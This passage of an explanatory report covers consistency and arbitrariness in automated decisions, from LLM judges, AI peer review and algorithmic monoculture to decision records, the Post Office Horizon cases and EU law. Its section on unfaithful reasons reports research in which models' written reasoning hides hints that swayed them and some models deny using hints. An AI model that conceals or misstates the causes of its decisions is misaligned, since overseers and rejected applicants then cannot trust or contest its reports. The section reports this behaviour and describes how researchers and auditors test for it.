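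Swapping the order changed the verdicts of the other set-ups in 11 to 38 per cent of trials. Ordinary variation between runs explains some of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 90 per cent of the time when it saw no arguments, so ordinary variation may explain all of its 11 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so two runs would disagree at most about 6 per cent of the time. Swapping the order changed 18 per cent of its verdicts, so the order itself probably affected them.

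Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest among the advocates, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs (kappa 0.12), so their judgements are a weak standard for comparison. No human judges decided the same trials, so it remains an open question whether a skilled advocate sways models more than people.

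### What people and models call reasonable

Courts often have to decide what is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 500 people and 26 models. They asked about half of the people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

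The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the people's answers, but they were usually less varied. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, for example. Some of the typical answers also differed considerably:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
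| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour governments and companies more than people do. However, the models set lower limits than people did on what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate and on the number of data breaches acceptable at a technology company. Some models may also have reproduced an existing legal limit, such as the 90-day period that US immigration law generally sets for removing someone after a final order, instead of assessing what was reasonable.

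The models also agreed somewhat more closely with respondents who were white, male, older or better educated. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), however, reports that models judged hidden fees in contracts to be more enforceable than fair, which was closer to the views of ordinary consumers than to those of legal professionals. The group a model most resembles in its judgements may therefore depend on the question.

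The Duke University researchers gave the models only the question and told them not to explain their answers. A model that read a full case file might answer differently. But if a court used models for bare estimates like these, the estimates would be less noisy, and on questions such as detention the models would share a tendency to favour the government.

### Reviewing research papers

The human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiments often disagreed about which papers to accept. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared people and AI on another part of a reviewer's job, helping authors improve a paper.

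King and Worthington used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88 per cent of the authors who answered a survey rated their reviews as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the experts' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, another company's model, then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which.

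Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one overall in every pair. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87 per cent of pairs on each of seven aspects, such as methods and communication. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders of presentation, which guards against the order effects that Suttle and Lillis found. When GPT-5.5 could also read the paper under review, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

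Because an AI judge and an AI reviewer might share tastes that people do not, King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to compare ten of the pairs. According to Turner, the editors did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews kept their advantage after the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones.

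These results make it unlikely that the preference came only from an AI judge's bias toward AI prose, but three editors and ten pairs are a small test of a broad claim. Erz (2026) relays further criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*: few of the papers used qualitative methods, an LLM generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects.

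Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists with subject expertise spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

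The criticisms also overlapped much more between two AI reviewers (21.0 per cent) than between two human reviewers (3.1 per cent). A second AI review is therefore less likely than a second human review to give an editor new criticisms, even if each AI review is better on its own.

None of this shows that AI would make better decisions about what to publish. As Turner points out, King and Worthington did not test those decisions. They also did not measure whether papers improved after their authors read the reviews.

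### Choosing which research to do

Models have done much worse at choosing between proposals for research not yet carried out. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only judgements that the researchers reported strong confidence in, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

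Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another experienced person. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce at least 60 per cent agreement about one time in 25.

The researchers may not have had enough time to think their preferences through. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. More time might change both the researchers' preferences and Fable 5's.

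The test also treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, though no one has carried out both projects in each pair to see which was more useful. A reader can check a reviewer's criticism against the finished paper, but the value of a proposal depends on results that do not exist yet. People find such predictions hard too, as the later citations of the accepted NeurIPS papers showed.

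## Consistent decisions that are still arbitrary

When an outcome is hard to predict, several models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. An organisation has to choose one. Its decisions may then be perfectly repeatable, but some people would have got a different answer from another model that was about as accurate.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because the decider is inconsistent, or because there is no good reason for the rule, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Automation can remove the inconsistency, but it will apply a baseless rule as consistently as a sound one.

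### Equally good models that disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this problem *predictive multiplicity*. They illustrate it with 100 people in four equal groups and a kind of model too simple to get all four groups right. Recast as loan decisions, their example looks like this:

| Group of 25 | Would repay | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
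|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| 2 | Yes | Grant | Grant | Refuse | Grant |
| 3 | Yes | Grant | Refuse | Grant | Grant |
| 4 | No | Grant | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each of the four models gives the right answer for 75 applicants, and no model of this kind does better. Yet any two of them give different answers for 50 applicants, and no applicant gets the same answer from all four.

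Marx and colleagues propose two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose answers would change if the organisation switched to one competing model. In the loan example, ambiguity is 100 per cent and discrepancy is 50 per cent. When two models give opposite yes-or-no answers about a person, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. This limits discrepancy, and the limit is lower when the models are more accurate.

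They applied these measures to 5,380 records from an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In about a third of cases, the best simple scoring formula wrongly predicted whether someone would be arrested again. Among formulas with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy 17 per cent. Across eight sets of US records, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. In predictions of violent crime, the choice of formula could change the answer for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people.

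A newer study found less disagreement. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 near-equal models from Catalan prison records and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about people close to the line between high and low risk.

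The Catalan models also had to meet extra conditions, such as lowering a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have kept them more similar. But Singh and Castillo did not find every model that qualified, so the true ambiguity could be higher than 30 per cent. When Marx and colleagues ran a quick search of 1,100 models on the COMPAS records, they found an ambiguity of only 10 per cent instead of 44.

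A person who makes the final decision may offset some of this arbitrariness. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past applications and another on two years. The models gave 73.2 per cent of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is also compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in.

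### When an arbitrary choice becomes unfair

A rejected borrower might ask why the lender used a model that refused the loan when an equally accurate one would have approved it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the term "crisis of justifiability" for this difficulty.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that one such decision wrongs the borrower. They argue that people have no general right to non-arbitrary decisions from private employers and lenders, though they do in settings such as criminal justice. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but the candidates can apply elsewhere. They think the moral problem begins when many employers use the same criteria, because the same people are then shut out everywhere. This can happen even if the model passes standard tests of fairness between groups.

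The textbook chapter argues more strictly that when a decision matters a great deal to someone, making it without a good reason is disrespectful, even if that person can apply to another employer. On either view, an arbitrary decision is worse when the person has nowhere else to apply.

### Mistakes that every employer shares

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same suitable candidate is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If all five use the same model, the chance is 0.1. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference.

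Using different models helps only if they wrongly reject different people. Suppose all five models share a flaw that causes half of each employer's wrong rejections. All five would then reject the same suitable candidates about 5 per cent of the time, 5,000 times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites a report that over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used the same hiring vendor, HireVue. Companies may customise what they buy, so their decisions may differ.

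Monoculture can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own recruiters' independent ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its recruiters' ranking instead, it can often hire their first choice, who may be a better candidate.

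A small example shows how this can trap them. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. For a firm's own recruiters, each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves the probability of a ranking. For the algorithm, it multiplies the probability by 0.46. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire:

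| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it they get 61.8 each, less than the 62.1 they had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which this happens. The loss here is small, and both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm if it were slightly better and put the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time.

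Later theoretical work is also less alarming. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms account for competitors using the same ranking instead of simply following it. Neither conclusion offers much reassurance to a candidate whom every firm rejects, because overall welfare measures the quality of the people hired, not whether the same people are rejected repeatedly.

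### How often language models make the same mistake

Employers who choose different language models may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may therefore be no more diverse than the ones tested.

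*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

How much of this counts as monoculture depends on what it is compared with. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that models can agree more than expected just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly and guess independently on the hard half, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each scores 75 per cent. A calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 62.5 per cent of questions, but they actually do so on 75 per cent. Looking only at questions that both models got wrong, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem, but models may still choose the same wrong answer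 because it is more plausible than the others.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so this figure does not measure wrongful exclusion.

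A second simulation limited each firm to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. Applicants who found jobs liked them better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest model from each company, so accuracy mattered more to them than diversity.

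### What inconsistent decisions can teach

Variation between deciders spreads mistakes over different people. It can also produce evidence that a consistent decider would never collect. For example, an employer who always rejects a certain type of applicant has no record of how they would have performed.

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019) models this effect mathematically. A recruiter prefers one type of candidate, although the other type is more likely to pass a job test. The recruiter is inconsistent, perhaps because of mood or the weather, and sometimes picks the other type. Each lapse is an accidental experiment. If 500 of 10,000 chosen candidates are of the other type and 300 of those 500 pass, an algorithm can learn that their pass rate is 60 per cent and start recommending them.

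The algorithm has to learn from the test results, not from the recruiter's choices. The lapses must also be unrelated to the candidates' real ability. If the recruiter made exceptions only for brilliant candidates, their results would make the whole group look better than it is.

Cowgill finds that a little noise is enough to correct biases that greatly reduce productivity. Smaller biases need more noise, and removing bias completely requires extreme conditions. With too little noise, the algorithm preserves the bias or makes it worse. Accidental noise is also an inefficient way to learn, so an employer could instead interview a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects.

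### Voting among models

Training many models and taking a vote makes the result less sensitive to chance variation in training than relying on a single model. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) warns that voting also hides the disagreement between models, which makes the decision harder to challenge. An organisation can reveal that disagreement by publishing the vote count. But voting does not prevent systemic exclusion, because a panel of models used by every employer rejects the same people everywhere, just as a single model would.

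Voting also adds little when the voters make the same mistakes, as Kota's three models did. If every pair of voters has an error correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million to less than 1.5. Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that layered safety systems assume their parts fail under different conditions.

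Singh and Castillo tested another rule, which gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. It follows the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Compared with a single model fitted for accuracy, it cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43 to 28 per cent. But the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17 to 31 per cent, which puts the public at more risk. The rule works only when a favourable decision for one person doesn't take anything from another, so it can't be used to allocate jobs or university places.

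### Lotteries for close calls

Jain and colleagues propose allocating scarce goods by lottery. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a person with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance of getting the good. If one patient has a 51 per cent chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49 per cent, a fixed rule gives the second patient no chance of getting the kidney. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim would give them nearly equal chances.

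The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could favour someone with a far weaker claim. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest randomising only the close cases. With 400 applicants for 100 places, for example, the top 50 would get places outright and the next 100 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 50.

One test of a partial lottery used Swiss data on unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3 per cent of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by only 0.8 per cent. In separate simulations with more than two deciders, the share of people rejected by every decider fell by over 20 per cent, with a 2 per cent loss in expected accuracy.

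Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where courts must judge each defendant separately. They also do not accept ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because nothing ensures that it gives people chances in proportion to their claims.

Creel and Hellman consider the objection that someone who is denied something important is owed a reason, and a lottery doesn't provide one. They answer that the organisation can have a reason for holding the lottery, such as fairness between people it cannot reliably rank. That may be a good reason for the procedure, but it still doesn't explain to the loser why the other person got the job.

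Many people find it unconvincing. Meyer and colleagues gave 358 US adults pairs of options for deciding a case when two equally good models disagree. People chose a human expert in 79.5 per cent of the pairs that included one, and a random outcome in 27.9 per cent of the pairs that included that. They usually preferred keeping the original model's answer to drawing lots. But when experts disagree as much as the judges and reviewers in earlier studies did, sending a close case to whoever is on duty is also a kind of lottery, in which nobody knows the odds or records the draw.

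### A random draw that anyone can repeat

A computer can make a random draw reproducible, so that the losers can check it. In Kroll and colleagues' version of the green-card lottery, the organisation commits to its list and rules before a source outside its control produces a public random number. A weighted draw can do the same if the organisation also commits to the weight w of each claim. Software then hashes the random number together with each candidate's reference and the organisation's name, and converts the result into a number u between 0 and 1. It calculates u^(1/w) for each candidate, and those with the highest results win.

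Suppose one candidate has a weight of 0.6 and draws 0.5, while another has a weight of 0.3 and draws 0.6. Their results are 0.32 and 0.18, so the candidate with the stronger claim wins despite the lower draw. If the two drew repeatedly, that candidate would win two times in three on average.

Creel and Hellman call an algorithm that uses randomness "reproducible at a higher level of abstraction". In a weighted lottery, a new random number could produce different winners, but anyone who repeats the calculation with the recorded number and list of candidates will get the original winners. A candidate can therefore confirm that nobody altered the draw, but not that the weights were fair.

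Including the organisation's name in the hash matters when several employers use the same public number. Without it, a candidate with the same reference at every employer would also draw the same u at each one, and an unlucky draw would count against them everywhere.

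## Records, stated reasons and the right to challenge a decision

Anyone who wants to dispute an automated decision depends on the organisation for a record of what happened, reasons they can argue with, and someone with the power to change the result. Similarly, a losing candidate can check a lottery only if the organisation kept the list of candidates, the weights and the random number.

### What the record has to hold

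Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. Each part of the record answers a question that a rejected applicant might ask:

| What the employer keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The file exactly as the model received it | Did the model see all my documents, and only mine? |
| Copies of any web pages or database entries the model consulted | Did it rely on something false or out of date? |
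| The dated model version, or a hash of the model file | Did I get the same model as everyone else? |
| The instructions, temperature, random seed and other settings | Did someone change the criteria for me? |
| The full output, and the rule that turned it into a decision | Does the rejection follow from what the model wrote? |
| Every human intervention: who, when, what they saw and what they changed | Did a person really consider my case? |
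| Times, with a commitment published on the day | Did anyone edit the record afterwards? |

Employers could easily neglect the entry on human interventions, because it records what their own staff did. If a reviewer approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, the recorded times show that the review was a formality.

A log of a model's use also matters when a person is supposed to decide but the model does the work. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI. It also discusses how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no obvious blunders, such as invented citations. A signed award does not show whether a person or a model drafted it, but a log of the arbitrator's exchanges with the model would help to show how much the arbitrator relied on it.

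### Reasons that miss the cause

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the decision. People can give unfaithful explanations without lying, as the shoppers in the stocking experiment did.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

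A judge who has spent days on a case probably knows more about what decided it than someone who chooses quickly between faces knows about that choice. But expertise does not seem to remove the problem, since none of the South Dakota judges who avoided the damages cap, contrary to the designated law, mentioned it in their opinions.

Researchers can test a model's explanations more directly by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these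 cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

Rates are much lower when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models questions such as whether one place is further south than another, then swapped the two places. A model that answers "yes" both times has contradicted itself, and models that did so often wrote a plausible argument for each answer. The researchers found this pattern in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Their method detects only omissions that lead to contradictions, so it would miss a bias that left the two answers consistent with each other.

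Whether a model's written reasoning reveals an influence also depends on the kind of influence. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them to use them. The written reasoning then almost always revealed the hint. Rejected applicants are likely to worry about the influence of their name or writing style, but these need no working out, so they can affect a decision without appearing in the written reasoning.

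*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions but did not appear in its stated reasons. Software proposed possible factors and altered them in the files to see whether the decisions changed. It found familiar factors such as gender and race, as well as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the applicant's writing. Asking the model afterwards may not reveal these factors. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) found that models would deny having used a hint even when they were allowed to use it. Training that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make omissions more common.

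An auditor can test a model's stated reason for a decision. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, the auditor can add five years of experience to the file and run the model on it several times, to allow for ordinary variation. If the model keeps rejecting the applicant, lack of experience was probably not decisive.

### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

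Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics often demand more of algorithms than of people. When an official refuses a permit, the applicant gets reasons that refer to facts and aims. Nobody asks for an account of what happened in the official's brain, which would be useless to the applicant. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should generally have to provide only the same practical kind of explanation. A stricter standard is also harmful if it leads an organisation to abandon an accurate system and return to people whose explanations are no more faithful.

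In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations. Several considerations support this view. A flaw in a widely used model affects far more applicants than one manager's prejudice. People also have a rough idea of what might sway another person, such as tiredness or a shared background, and can ask about it, but few would think to ask whether a model had weighed the formality of a cover letter. An official who gives false reasons can also be cross-examined and lose their job.

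Much of the disagreement comes from using "explanation" to mean both the justification for a decision and its cause. A court hearing an appeal mainly wants a justification, meaning reasons that would support the decision if they were true. Mr Rabot's judge gave one by showing the calculation. There is little reason to expect a better justification from a machine than from a judge. A discrimination claim depends on what caused the decision, and the reasons given by a person or a model are not reliable evidence of that. In these cases it is reasonable to demand more of machines, in the form of records and enough access to test the system, since better-written reasons would not help much.

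### The Post Office cases

A right to challenge software is little use if only the other side has the records. From 1999 the UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built and run by the company that became Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself for theft or false accounting. The courts wrongly convicted hundreds based on Horizon's figures.

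English law made computer-generated figures hard to contest. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer was working properly or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the accused produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

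The accused therefore had to find the fault first, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for IT, told the government that defendants had struggled to get system logs, error reports and documentation. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon before a jury convicted her in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

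The presumption can mislead even when it is true of nearly every transaction. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 2,000. It is right 99.95 per cent of the time but still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause 40 real ones, most of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are software errors. To decide whether a particular shortfall was real, the court needs that branch's own logs.

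The government maintains that the presumption was not the main cause. According to DIGIT, it blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. The government is partly right. Courts had also let prosecutors satisfy section 69 with fairly basic testimony from someone familiar with the computer, so the old rule might not have saved Misra. But the burden of proof determines who loses when the records are missing, and under the presumption that is the accused. If prosecutors had to prove the system was reliable, the Post Office would have needed the logs to win.

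In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. It wanted any reform to cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed excluding breathalyser readings, although software produces those too. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025.

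PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, responded that neither section 69 nor the presumption suits AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching system may be working as designed even when it identifies the wrong person, so proof that it was "operating correctly" would not show whether the match was right.

In 2026, Parliament considered an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported it, partly because of AI and deepfakes (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Ministers had resisted similar proposals before. One argued in April 2024 that "Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", so a change could impede prosecutors (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Baroness Kidron replied that evidence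 so common could not be allowed to stay "above the law".

Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that by 10 March peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, and to leave the presumption unchanged. Kidron asked how an accused person would make their case "without having proper access to the system". New rules could address this by requiring prosecutors to hand over logs and lists of known faults early.

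The presumption appears to have remained in force into late 2026. The government's page now has a note that the consultation dates from the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, but it still lists the consultation as closed, with a summary of the responses to follow "in due course".

Evidence is also disappearing over time. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March that the Post Office had at first said it had no information about Capture, and that campaigners had to piece the details together. The first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing it, but the convicted sub-postmistress had already died.

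### What European law requires

EU law gives people some rights before a case reaches court, and puts duties on the organisations that build and use the software:

| Requirement | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention, and a chance to contest a fully automated decision | GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| Meaningful information about the logic of such a decision | GDPR, Article 15 | 25 May 2018 |
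| Automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk AI | AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| An explanation of the AI's role in a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect before December 2027 |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based *solely* on automated processing. An organisation might try to avoid this by having a person sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice limited that tactic in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

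In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims its method is a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

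A company can give this kind of explanation for a fixed scoring formula by changing one number. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the company would have to run the original and altered files many times and report how often each succeeded.

The AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit, education and public benefits as high-risk. Its rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to the dates in the table. They did not postpone the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter. But that right depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so probably few people can use it yet.

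Even when they apply, the logging rules will not guarantee that an auditor can replay a decision from its record. High-risk systems must automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most of them the Act does not list the items to keep. It does so only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the logs must include details like the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, but many sub-postmasters did not learn that Horizon was at fault until years after their convictions.

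The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. It does not specify how many decisions they should check.

### How much a sample of reviewed cases can show

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire, can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and does not handle severe acne.

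ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan for checking it:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a physician reviews 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a clinician.

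Suppose the physicians review 100 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases reviewed, with no errors found | True error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
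| 500 | 0.6% |

According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. That would bring the total to 600 and lower the limit to 0.5 per cent.

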